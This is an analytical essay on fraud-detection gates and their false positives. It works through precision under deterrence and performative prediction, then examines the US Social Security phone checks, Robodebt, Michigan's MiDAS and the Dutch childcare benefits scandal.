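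Officials in the United States also treated a failure to respond as possible evidence of fraud. In spring 2025 the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, introduced new checks on people who phoned to change the bank account that receives their payments. In four weeks the checks flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that up to 72% of the people flagged did not resubmit their requests, "a strong indicator that many attempts may not have been legitimate". The article points out that these may have been real people who gave up. Callers now needed a one-time code from an online account, and those who couldn't get one had to visit an office.

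Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, proposed the opposite test on a podcast quoted by Fortune (2025). He said the easiest way to find a fraudster is to stop payments and listen, because "whoever screams is the one stealing". This was a remark, not agency policy. But an institution that treats silence as guilt in one case and complaints as guilt in another has no way to discover a false positive.

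### When success looks like failure

Suppose a gate flags 950 attackers and 50 honest people in a month, so its precision is 95%. Most of the attackers hear about it and give up. The next month the gate flags 50 attackers and 50 honest people, so its precision falls to 50%. It harms honest people no more than before, and it has deterred a great deal of fraud that no longer appears in its records.

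| What happens | Attackers caught | Honest people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| Most attackers give up | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| The operator then tightens the gate | 55 | 100 | 35% |
| Attacks double instead, and the gate flags twice as many honest people | 1,900 | 100 | 95% |

An operator who sees precision fall to 50% may decide that the gate has stopped working and switch it off. Yeh, Lee and Pan of Persona, a company that sells identity checks, describe this mistake in *Threat Domain Partitioning and Sorted Rejection Labeling*. In their example, a new detector for stolen identity documents does very well in testing. Within hours of its release, fraudsters notice that stolen documents no longer work and stop using them. The detector's measured performance collapses, the company withdraws it, and the fraudsters come back. The paper gives no figures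 for this episode. It also lists the detection rate among the measures that drop, but that rate doesn't change if the gate still catches nine in ten of the few fraudsters who keep trying. Precision, however, has to fall if attackers leave and honest people don't.

Another operator might read the same numbers as a sign that attackers have learned to get past the gate. In the table's third row, this operator tightens the gate, which catches five more attackers and flags 50 more honest people. Precision falls again, to 35%. The operator could take this as confirmation and tighten further, so an initial success can lead to overshoot.

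High precision can also mislead. In the last row, attacks and the number of honest people flagged have both doubled, yet precision is still 95%. An operator who watches only precision would miss the extra harm, which shows up in the false positive rate.

Researchers call a prediction performative if acting on it changes what it is trying to predict. Juan Perdomo and three co-authors gave the idea a general form in *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed source. In their framework the source D(θ) depends on the deployed model θ, so the quantity to minimise is the expected loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

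PR(θ) = E[ loss(z; θ) ], with cases z drawn from D(θ)

An institution that keeps retraining on fresh data may settle on a stable model, one that is the best response to the data it produces. That model is not necessarily the best overall. In Frankel and Kartik's example, repeated re-estimation settled on a weight that was slightly too high.

Yeh and colleagues argue that fraud is harder than the usual textbook cases because attackers may leave altogether, which changes the base rate. They therefore keep a collection of known kinds of attack and test each detector on it, whether or not anyone is currently using those attacks. They measure false rejections on live traffic, since honest users do not adapt to the gate in the same way. This keeps deterrence from distorting the result, but it provides little information about attacks that nobody has collected yet.

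### Guarding against a threat nobody has measured

In March 2025 the SSA announced that people could no longer claim benefits by phone. It then restricted the ban to retirement, survivor and family benefits, and finally replaced it with an anti-fraud check on phone claims, which began on 14 April. Staff had to hold each claim for up to three business days while the check ran.

The changes came amid claims by the Trump administration that phone fraud was rampant. Aram Moghaddassi, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, told Fox News that 40% of calls to change bank details came from fraudsters. Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025) explained that the Social Security Administration's actual figure was that 40% of direct deposit fraud, in which someone redirects another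 person's payments, involved phone calls. If a million phone calls included 400 of 1,000 total frauds, 40% of the fraud would involve the phone, but only 0.04% of the calls would be fraudulent.

Direct deposit fraud was a real problem. *SSA Beneficiaries Did Not Always Authorize Direct Deposit Changes by Telephone* (2025), an audit by the Social Security Administration's inspector general, examined changes made by national helpline staff in the last three months of 2023. *Scope of unauthorized direct deposit* (2025), an excerpt from the audit's results, estimates that $2.2 million was diverted from about 1,197 people. These losses are a reason to check callers who want to change their bank details, but they are not evidence about people who phone to claim a pension for the first time. Staff generally regarded fraud in the two kinds of call as separate problems.

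The agency had expected its check to flag perhaps 70,000 of the 4.5 million phone claims it receives each year, or 1.6%, according to The Signal's *Social Security set to improve phone claim processing* (2025). In the first weeks it flagged fewer than 1% of more than 110,000 claims. According to internal documents seen by reporters, two claims had a high probability of fraud. Stephen Evangelista, the agency's deputy commissioner for operations, reported none in a memo of 9 May, *Strengthening Identity Assurance* (Evangelista, 2025). He wrote that the hold had cut field offices' ability to process phone retirement claims on time by 25%, just as new claims were reaching record levels, and he recommended ending it. The agency dropped the hold on 17 May but kept the check, which it said it was refining to flag only the claims most likely to be fraudulent.

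The small number of frauds caught does not prove that fraud was rare. The agency had announced the check publicly, so some fraudsters may have stayed away, and a poor detector would also have found nothing. Still, an institution should have some evidence of a threat before it slows down every honest claimant, and the best-known statistic was about something else. Kathleen Romig, a Social Security specialist at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, called the policy "a solution in search of a problem". Most of the harm was delay for everyone who claimed a retirement pension by phone. People the check flagged had to prove their identity in person.

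The child benefit case fits this explanation badly because HMRC had measured the threat. It first estimated that emigrants who kept claiming cost between £10 million and £30 million a year, and its pilot then found that such claims were common enough to be worth pursuing. But HMRC had not measured the gate it went on to use, which left out the payroll check and searched a longer period. Because of the longer period, some parents came under suspicion for absences that had ended before their child was born.

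The pilot also failed to reveal a problem in Northern Ireland, where people often fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin, crossing a land border where nobody records them. Of the 826 claimants there whom HMRC investigated in the rollout, it confirmed 744 as eligible, so precision was about 10%, compared with 39% overall. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs that the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. But 140 cases seem like enough to reveal an error rate anywhere near nine in ten, if somebody had counted them separately.

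HMRC has since excluded people who leave Northern Ireland through the Republic, and it now gives claimants a month to reply before suspending their payments. But it still faces pressure to widen the search. In September 2026, Marks wrote that he expected savings to fall short of the £350 million forecast. He suggested looking further back in time to make up some of the difference, with safeguards against investigating absences that predate a claim.

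### When false positives cost the institution money

A business that turns away honest customers loses the profit on their orders, which gives it a reason to be less strict. A shop that sells goods for £100 and makes £5 on each sale loses goods that cost it £95 when it accepts a fraudulent order, and £5 of profit when it refuses an honest one. It should therefore accept an order if the chance of fraud is below 5%. If a refused customer never comes back and would have brought in another £45 of profit, a wrongful refusal costs £50, and the shop should accept orders with up to a 34% chance of fraud.

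Companies that sell identity checks have to take this into account, as do AI companies competing for subscribers. At Persona, Yeh and colleagues start with the share of all users that a client can tolerate rejecting wrongly. They sort live cases by risk score and check them by hand, starting with the riskiest, until they have found as many false rejections as the target allows. With a target of 0.1% and a million users, they stop at the thousandth false rejection. They set the threshold at that case's score, then test how many attacks the detector catches at that threshold.

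| Honest users wrongly rejected, as a share of all users | Attacks the detector must typically catch | Recommended response to a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 40% | Automatic refusal |
| 0.1% | 60% | Automatic refusal, if the client is especially wary of risk |
| 1% | 80% | A second check or human review |

Persona's strictest limit on false rejections allows it to release a detector that misses up to 60% of the attacks in its test collection, so the company does not tighten until every attack is blocked. These figures are the company's rules of thumb, and Yeh and colleagues do not report how many honest people Persona's clients reject in practice.

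Even with this approach, the number of false rejections gradually increases, because Persona tests each new detector separately and their errors add up. The company tolerates the increase for a while, then recalibrates the whole system back to its target.

Institutions have the least incentive to avoid rejecting honest users when a refused person is worth little to them or has nowhere else to go. A bank earns almost nothing from a customer with a small balance, so the risk of a fine easily outweighs the lost business. A family refused child benefit can't claim it from another agency. False positives do take up public agencies' staff time, though. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the first rollout, and Evangelista cited the backlog of pension claims to his commissioner as the reason to end the three-day hold.

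## Were attackers the cause of Robodebt and Michigan's false fraud findings?

Attackers probably did not cause either one, although both governments said they were fighting fraud. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government demanded money back from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find tens of thousands of claimants guilty of fraud, and it later reversed most of those findings. The Michigan agency had missed some real fraud before it built the system. But both agencies spread people's wages evenly over months, and so credited many claimants with pay for weeks in which they had earned nothing.

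### How Australia checked wages before Robodebt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit shrinks as earnings rise above a set level, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*. The Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare office Centrelink, compared these reports with the annual wages that employers declared to the tax office and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated about 20,000 of them, those with the biggest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment.

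Many of the other 280,000 may not have involved any overpayment. Australia's tax year runs from July to June. Someone who works until December, loses the job and claims benefits from January will have wages on file at the tax office and no earnings on file at Centrelink, and both files will be correct. Under the old process, a compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer could require the employer to say when it had paid the wages.

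The data match flagged discrepancies, but officers had time to review only roughly the top 7% and left the rest alone.

### Spreading a year's wages over 26 fortnights

In 2015 the department proposed to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three past tax years, or about 289,000 a year, so the threshold had almost disappeared. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, later explained how the scheme worked in an overview that appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). After pilots in 2015, the department fully launched its online system in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, contacting as many people each week as its staff had previously investigated in a year.

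The process had five steps:

1. A computer compared the year's wages, as employers had declared them, with the earnings the recipient had reported.
2. If the figures differed, the department told the recipient to go online and explain.
3. If the recipient didn't reply, gave details that the department didn't accept or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the computer divided the wages evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had stated. That was often the whole tax year.
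4. Wherever the averaged wage was too high for the benefit the person had received that fortnight, the computer recorded an overpayment.
5. The department demanded the total back, often with a 10% penalty. It could deduct the money from current benefits, seize a tax refund or send in debt collectors.

Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefit with no earnings. The year's wages total A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight across all 26 fortnights. To keep the sums simple, assume the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight.

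| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | A$50 |
| False debt | none | A$450 |

The false debt comes to A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights, or A$6,435 with the penalty. Averaging also understates the worker's income in the first half of the year, but this doesn't help them because they weren't claiming anything then.

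Deanna Amato, whose court case later helped end the scheme, had almost exactly this history. She worked full-time for the first six months of the tax year, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit.

The rule would have been accurate for someone who held a steady job all year and hid it from Centrelink, but it was badly suited to most of the people it covered. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, analysed government data on people who received the main benefits between 2010 and 2019. He wrote on the website Austaxpolicy that, among recipients with earnings, income was stable over the tax year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and between 5% and 10% of parents. More than 80% of the people whose income varied had periods when it was over A$200 a fortnight above or below their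 average.

These figures show that the averaged wage was nearly always wrong, but not that nearly every debt was false, because someone with irregular work can also forget to report some of it. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Whiteford had written about averaging in 2017 and thought at the time that officials "can't possibly have done that".

### Making recipients disprove the debt

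Robodebt relied on recipients to correct its income averages, which did the most harm when left uncorrected. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. By late January 2017, the department had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

Some recipients had moved house and never saw the letter. Others went online and confirmed the annual earnings figure, which was correct, but nobody warned them that the computer would then spread it over the year. The department had left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would use the website. Those who tried to prove their earnings needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department had told people on its website to keep them for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people didn't want to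 tell a former boss that they had been on welfare.

The department's officers used to look further when someone didn't reply. Under Robodebt, the department treated the lack of a reply as enough to decide the case, as HMRC did with child benefit. HMRC at least had a record suggesting that the parents had left the country, while Centrelink had only an annual wage, which was consistent with the person having been completely honest.

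Richard Glenn, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, investigated after an outcry over false debts in the summer of 2016–17. His April 2017 report criticised the planning and testing but concluded that the system was "capable of accurately calculating the debt", according to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017). It could do so only for people who supplied their real fortnightly earnings. Glenn also noted that the computer was not finding many more discrepancies than the manual process had. This was true but not reassuring, because the match had always produced hundreds of thousands of discrepancies, and the new scheme differed in how readily it turned them into debts.

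### What officials knew, and what the scheme cost

The law bases a person's benefit on what they actually earn each fortnight. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would stay the same.

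A tribunal that hears benefit appeals later overturned some debts on the grounds that an average can't show what someone earned. The department corrected those cases and went on averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish its first-tier decisions, so few people noticed. In 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but Social Services did not act on it.

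Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first recipient's debt from other evidence, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averages could not support a debt without evidence of steady income. The government then settled the case of the second recipient, Amato, and in November the court declared that averaged tax data alone could not establish that someone owed money.

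In 2020 the government announced that it would repay or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. A Senate committee's final report, *Accountability and justice* (2022), gives slightly different totals of A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts and about 433,000 people. The government cancelled the debts because it had no lawful proof of them, and an unknown number of the people it released really had been overpaid, so these totals don't measure false positives.

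The government settled a class action in November 2020 for a further A$112 million in compensation. It agreed to pay another A$475 million in September 2025, after the Royal Commission had revealed how much officials knew. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible when the commission reported, quoted its estimate that the scheme had cost the Commonwealth A$971 million.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two former officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who approved the proposal as social services minister and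 later became prime minister. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because their key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court. SBS reported that a separate public service inquiry found that 12 officials, including two former heads of the department, had breached the service's code of conduct.

### Savings, not a wave of cheating

The government presented Robodebt as a way to "detect, investigate and deter suspected welfare fraud and non-compliance" (quoted in The New Daily, 2023). Morrison promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". These statements would be reasonable from a minister if recipients had been learning to beat the old data-matching system.

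The Royal Commission heard evidence that welfare fraud was "miniscule". That evidence isn't conclusive, because any measure of fraud can miss cheats whom nobody has caught. But the Commission's overview mentions no recipients who had worked out how to evade the match, and the scheme would have done little to stop them. Someone who understood the match could ask to be paid in cash, and the tax office would then have no wages to average. The government had a separate measure for serious fraud, Taskforce Integrity, which had federal police officers on loan. Ministers often mentioned it alongside the debt scheme, which made ordinary recipients with irregular earnings sound like criminals.

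The scale of Robodebt came from the budget. The package that contained it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from matching wages. The proposal forecast A$1.1 billion in gross savings from 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 per review. To reach that figure, the department needed a large share of the discrepancies to turn into debts, and it needed to do the work with few staff. Officials reasoned that because earlier years had produced hundreds of thousands of discrepancies, those years must hold a similar number of unclaimed debts. The Royal Commission pointed out that a discrepancy isn't a debt, and that staff had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files from each of those years.

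Robodebt therefore fits only some of the four links. The department drastically tightened its checks and wrongly pursued a great many honest people. But there is no sign of the first link, attackers who adapted, and the discrepancies that the department had left alone were evidence of unfinished paperwork more than of attackers getting through. A defender of the claim could reply that fear of cheats had the same effect as real ones. I think that is partly right about the politics, because suspicion of welfare recipients made the scheme easier to sell and, in early 2017, easier to defend. But it doesn't explain why the department chose averaging, which was attractive because it was cheap.

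### How Michigan turned a discrepancy into fraud

Michigan went further than Australia by accusing people of lying. A federal appeals court described the process in 2019 in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit brought by accused claimants. Michigan's system, MiDAS, compared claimants' reports with information from employers and other records. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits.

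Claimants had ten days to answer a questionnaire. If they didn't, the system recorded a fraud finding, and some of the available answers led to the same result. The agency sent many of the questionnaires to online unemployment accounts that people had stopped checking because they had found work.

Claimants found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits along with a penalty of up to four times their value, plus interest. Someone who had supposedly received $2,000 too much could owe $10,000 before interest. The agency took the money from wages and tax refunds. Gretchen Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* describes claimants who lost their homes or went bankrupt.

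An unanswered questionnaire is very weak evidence of fraud. Intent distinguishes fraud from a mistake, and a person who never opened a message has revealed nothing about their intent. The default allowed the agency to find fraud without establishing intent.

Many of the mismatches were false because Michigan employers report wages by the quarter, and the agency averaged them over the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for seven weeks, then claims benefits for the six weeks they are out of work. Their total pay is $9,100, which averages $700 a week, so they seem to have hidden $700 of earnings in every week of the claim. Australia made the same error over a longer period, but Michigan also added a fraud penalty.

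In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency explained why it had reversed 6,872 fraud findings (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). It reversed 72% of them, or about 4,900, because they relied on averaged quarterly wages. The US Department of Labor had told the state that it could not use such averages to show that someone had worked in a particular week. The agency reversed another 15% after it reached the claimant and learned something new, and 7.5% because of information that had arrived after the original decision and was already on file.

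### How many of the findings were wrong?

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from the first batch of cases that the state reviewed, as Michigan Public's *State review* reported. Later accounts, including Carr's, give it as the error rate of the whole system, but the state's final count was lower.

| Cases | Reviewed | Findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, first batch | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
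| Decided by computer, final count | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| With staff involved, count in May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| With staff involved, final count | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| All cases, final count | 62,784 | about 44,100 | 70% |

The final figures come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), except the third-column totals, which are calculated from its percentages. They match the 70% reported in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*. If the final computer-decided total includes the first batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining cases, so the first batch was unusually bad. The review covered only people who had not appealed, and another 4,955 cases had already gone through appeals.

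If every reversal was correct, about 15% of the computer's own fraud findings were right, compared with about 56% of those with some staff involvement. These shares can be low simply because fraud is rare, but the reasons the Michigan agency gave for its reversals point to a bad rule.

Staff probably caught some errors, but their involvement may not explain the whole gap between 85% and 44%. The computer had selected the cases that staff handled, and it may have passed on the ones where the evidence was different from the start. The 72% figure comes from cases in which staff had taken part, so they were also working with the same averages. An investigator who accepts that a claimant earned $700 a week will find the claimant's report of zero suspicious, however carefully they read the file, so people can't be much of a check on a gate if they share its false premise.

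A reversal doesn't prove that a claimant was owed the money. In its final announcement, the agency said that most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to commit fraud. In other cases, it had relied on wages that the claimant hadn't earned during the weeks in question.

This is hard to reconcile with the reasons it gave in May, when averaging was the reason for 72% of the reversals and only 5% involved a clear finding of no overpayment. The difference may be partly because the May figures cover only cases with staff involvement, which ultimately made up less than a quarter of all reversals. The standard of proof also matters, because the agency reversed a finding that relied on averages unless the employer produced a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. Some real overpayments may have gone unproven, and some people may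 have been counted as overpaid because nobody could show that they weren't.

Someone who was overpaid by mistake is still a false positive when a fraud check flags them. Michigan was entitled to ask for the extra benefits back, but it had no grounds to call the person a fraudster and add a penalty of up to four times that amount.

Michigan stopped issuing automatic findings of fraud in August 2015. In 2017 it dropped criminal charges against 186 people and began refunding $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement of *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action on behalf of about 3,000 claimants who had waited nearly nine years. That comes to roughly $6,700 each before legal costs.

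### Fraud that Michigan had missed

Michigan fits the claim better than Australia, because the state had good reason to think its old system was letting fraud through. In 2011 its Auditor General estimated that mistakes and fraud at the unemployment office had cost $260 million. Pluta reported in *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* that the auditors' sample contained thousands of accidental overpayments the state had never recovered, and frauds it had failed to detect. The agency disputed some of the cases the auditors had called fraud.

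The second link has some support, since the gate was missing people it should have caught. There is much less evidence for the first link, that attackers adapted. Unemployment in Michigan had risen above 14% during the recession that began in 2008, and the agency was struggling with a flood of claims. Overworked staff miss more fraud even if fraudsters behave as before. To show that attackers adapted, the audit would have needed evidence that cheats had changed their methods, for instance by inventing employers once they learned which records the agency checked. Pluta mentions no such change and describes an agency that could not keep up. Organised gangs attacked American unemployment systems during the pandemic, but by then Michigan had long since stopped using automatic findings of fraud.

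The state also had a financial motive. It had borrowed almost $4 billion from the federal government to pay unemployment benefits, and Carr lists raising revenue among the purposes of MiDAS, along with improving efficiency and reducing fraud. The fund that received penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. State legislators then took $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

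A fiftyfold increase would make any treasurer reluctant to question it, but it doesn't show that officials designed the questionnaire to raise money, and some of the penalties were probably deserved. In 2016 the agency defended itself by saying it wanted to help people who were entitled to benefits "while remaining vigilant in terms of fraud". But Michigan could have remained vigilant without assuming that people earned the same amount each week. It could have used no averages, waited for people to answer, and still investigated everyone the auditors were worried about.

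### How the errors multiplied

A bad rule alone needn't harm many people. Australian officers sometimes used average earnings before Robodebt, often after the recipient had agreed that the figure matched their real earnings. There were 20,000 reviews a year and a person made inquiries, so there was a fair chance that someone would notice a wrong average.

Robodebt removed that protection and multiplied the number of cases. If 60% of people didn't reply, as in the pilots, and as many as one in ten of them had steady earnings, averaging would give the wrong income for 10,800 people in a single week's batch of 20,000 letters. Not all of them would end up with a false debt, since some would have stopped reporting their wages properly. But the department couldn't tell which ones, because it had chosen not to make further inquiries.

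In Michigan, a reversed burden of proof made a bad rule worse. Averaging made it look as if claimants had hidden wages, and the state then treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of intent. Both were weak evidence, but together they were enough for a formal finding of fraud, often without a person looking at the file.

Both agencies made these errors without any attacker, which also made the errors easier to find, because irregular work doesn't change to evade a computer. In 2014 about 53% of Australian casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next, a share that Whiteford describes as broadly stable since 2008. Social Services held the benefit records that he later used to work out how few recipients had steady incomes, and a few weeks with those records in 2015 would probably have been enough to stop the plan. Instead, Human Services launched the online system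 nationally without properly evaluating its pilot, and it had scheduled the first tests of its screens with real users for the following year.

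## How did a real fraud lead to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

Unlike Robodebt and Michigan's false fraud findings, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had a clear attacker behind it. On 21 April 2013, the TV programme Brandpunt exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used false addresses to collect Dutch rent and healthcare benefits. The government promised stricter checks, and the tax authority then treated tens of thousands of honest parents as fraudsters. However, the gang's scheme did not involve childcare benefit, and the repayment rule that ruined many of the parents dated from 2009.

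### Paying first and checking later

Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of daycare or a childminder, and poorer parents get a larger part. Parents have to pay the rest, which officials call the own contribution. The benefits office of the Dutch tax authority pays this benefit and several others. Frans Weekers, the state secretary responsible for the tax authority, wrote in a 2013 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the office paid about 6.9 million applicants a total of €12 billion a year.

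The benefits office paid in monthly advances and often could not verify a claim until the year was over. A committee of the Tweede Kamer questioned ministers and senior officials under oath. Its 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), found that until 2011 an inadequate computer system had forced the office to check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later.

Swindlers could take the advances and disappear. Honest parents had already spent the money on childcare, so those wrongly flagged for fraud were left with a debt instead of a refused claim.

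### How big was the fraud?

An MP told the Tweede Kamer in a 2013 debate that all the benefits fraud detected so far had cost €95 million. That is about 0.8% of one year's payments, although nobody knows how much fraud went undetected. Other MPs wrote in parliamentary questions that the tax authority's investigators had dealt with 280 cases of organised benefits fraud, 183 of them since September 2011. Either attacks were becoming more common or investigators had started looking harder.

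Judging by the published sums, the Bulgarian cases made up a small part of this. *Rapportage naar aanleiding van Toeslagendebat van 15 januari 2014* (2014), a government progress report, lists €4.03 million that the authority was reclaiming from 805 Bulgarians, including €0.98 million in fines. About €1 million of the total concerned childcare benefit. The government stressed that these 805 people were separate from the criminal fraud cases, whose money it could not reclaim until the investigation ended, so the gang's takings would be in addition to the €4.03 million.

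### The crackdown

On 28 May 2013, five weeks after the broadcast, the tax authority set up a management team to fight fraud. In the minutes of the first meeting, officials wrote that the good would suffer along with the bad. They wanted to prevent this as far as possible but didn't record how. Weekers visited the benefits office in June and told staff he had had enough. He also warned parliament that honest people might have to wait longer for their money.

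That autumn the finance ministry completed a plan to give the office €25 million a year for extra checks, provided it recouped the money each year by paying out less in undue benefits. Of this, €16.5 million came from the childcare budget. Staff called the plan the "fraud business case", but the office's director at the time testified that the savings came from routine corrections of wrong claims. An office can meet such a target by correcting honest mistakes as easily as by catching fraud.

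The target still shaped the office's work five years later. In late 2018 managers moved staff from handling objections to making extra checks for overpayments, so a new director had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks on her second working day.

The tax authority was also short of money. Weekers told a Tweede Kamer (2023) inquiry that he had faced cuts of about €400 million to a budget of €2.6 billion. The cuts gave the benefits office another reason, unrelated to the gang, to prefer mass checks to individual ones.

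In February 2014 the fraud team lowered the threshold for stopping a benefit from "serious doubt" to "reasonable doubt". The director testified that staff were under great pressure to tackle fraud and that he thought at the time there was a lot of it. The office had also decided in 2013 not to send reminders to people who didn't answer its questions.

### Suspecting all of an agency's clients

In August 2013 the authority created a team called Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to pursue people who organised fraud for others. Many of its targets were childminding agencies, which match parents with childminders. When CAF suspected an agency, the benefits office often announced that it would stop paying all the agency's clients from a set date. Parents had until then to prove they were entitled to the money, and even the smallest flaw in their paperwork could count against them.

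Senior officials assumed that 80% of a suspected agency's clients were in the wrong and 20% honest. That amounts to guessing a precision of 80% and accepting 60 false positives for every 300 parents flagged. One of the officials later told the Tweede Kamer committee that nobody had measured these percentages. The authority's director-general accepted the approach on condition that parents could get wrong decisions corrected. But the office explained its decisions badly and handled objections slowly, without a reviewer independent of whoever made the original decision.

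In the best-known case, CAF 11, the suspicion about the agency turned out to be wrong. Municipal health services had raised concerns about the agency, Dadim, in 2011, and CAF visited 16 of its childminders in late 2013. On 10 April 2014, an official who worked for both CAF and the benefits office ordered benefits stopped for about 302 parents, giving little or no reason on the form. CAF did not inspect the agency's administration until late May. Investigators and prosecutors then concluded there was no fraud at Dadim.

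The authority no longer had a good reason to suspect these 302 families more than any others, though even an honest agency can have dishonest clients. It pursued the families anyway, and a single missing document could lead it to reclaim several years of benefit.

The social affairs ministry adopted a similar plan in 2014 to drive bad agencies out of business. One method was to stop the benefits of parents with flawed records, whom the proposal called "fraudulent parents". The ministry already knew that about 80% of the timesheets it would ask for were missing. Since most parents would fail this check, it couldn't separate fraudsters from parents with a disorganised childminder.

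### Losing €10,000 over €100

In 2009 the benefits office was investigating agencies such as De Appelbloesem, which told parents that they could have childcare without paying their share of the cost. The office asked the state advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could cancel a parent's whole benefit if the parent had not paid that share. He advised looking at each case and reducing the benefit, though he thought full cancellation was legally arguable. The office chose full cancellation because it regarded these parents as fraudsters. It later applied the same rule to administrative flaws such as a missing signature.

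Suppose a year of childcare costs €11,000 and the benefit covers €10,000. The parent should pay the remaining €1,000 but can show payments of only €900. The table compares the rule the office chose with three alternatives.

| Rule | Benefit kept | Amount to repay | Monthly payment over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | €0 | €10,000 | €417 |
| Cut the benefit by the missing share of the contribution (10%) | €9,000 | €1,000 | €42 |
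| Collect only the missing contribution | €9,900 | €100 | €4 |
| Base the benefit on the costs actually paid | €9,909 | €91 | €4 |

The second rule comes from an example that Marseille, a law professor, gave the committee. He was convinced that the courts would have allowed it. The third rule resembles a plan for De Appelbloesem's clients that Weekers approved on 17 December 2012. The government adopted the fourth rule in December 2019.

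Under the all-or-nothing rule, the debt depended on the size of the benefit, not the size of the mistake. Parents with the lowest incomes received the largest benefits, so they tended to face the largest debts.

Courts and lawmakers helped keep the rule in place. In 2005 parliament had passed the law on income-related benefits without a hardship clause, which would have let officials make exceptions. The cabinet had argued that the office needed to work like a machine and that exceptions would disrupt it.

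On 19 December 2012, two days after Weekers approved his milder plan, the highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, ruled on one of these cases. It upheld the decision to cancel a parent's entire benefit because the parent could not show that they had paid all the costs. The benefits office had chosen this strict reading of the law and asked the courts to approve it, but officials now told Weekers that he no longer had a choice. On 1 February 2013 he agreed to reclaim everything.

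They may have had more freedom than they thought. Another law professor, Zijlstra, thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that the court would have changed course earlier if the office had argued for a milder rule. In June 2016 the court held that the office could not even take into account costs that a parent had been shown to have paid. The court abandoned this position on 23 October 2019, without any change in the law.

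Parents who owed money could normally ask for a payment plan that matched their income, and after two years the tax authority stopped actively collecting whatever remained. It refused such plans to anyone it accused of "intent or gross negligence". These parents had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, and if they fell behind, the authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home.

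The office gave 25,000 to 35,000 people this label between 2012 and 2019. It used a minimum debt when deciding whom to label, which made the all-or-nothing rule even more harmful, because a parent who had underpaid by €100 could owe €10,000 and look like a fraudster because of the size of that debt. In February 2016 an official proposed clearing a backlog of 7,000 requests for payment plans by labelling everyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, without checking them. The committee could not establish whether the office did this.

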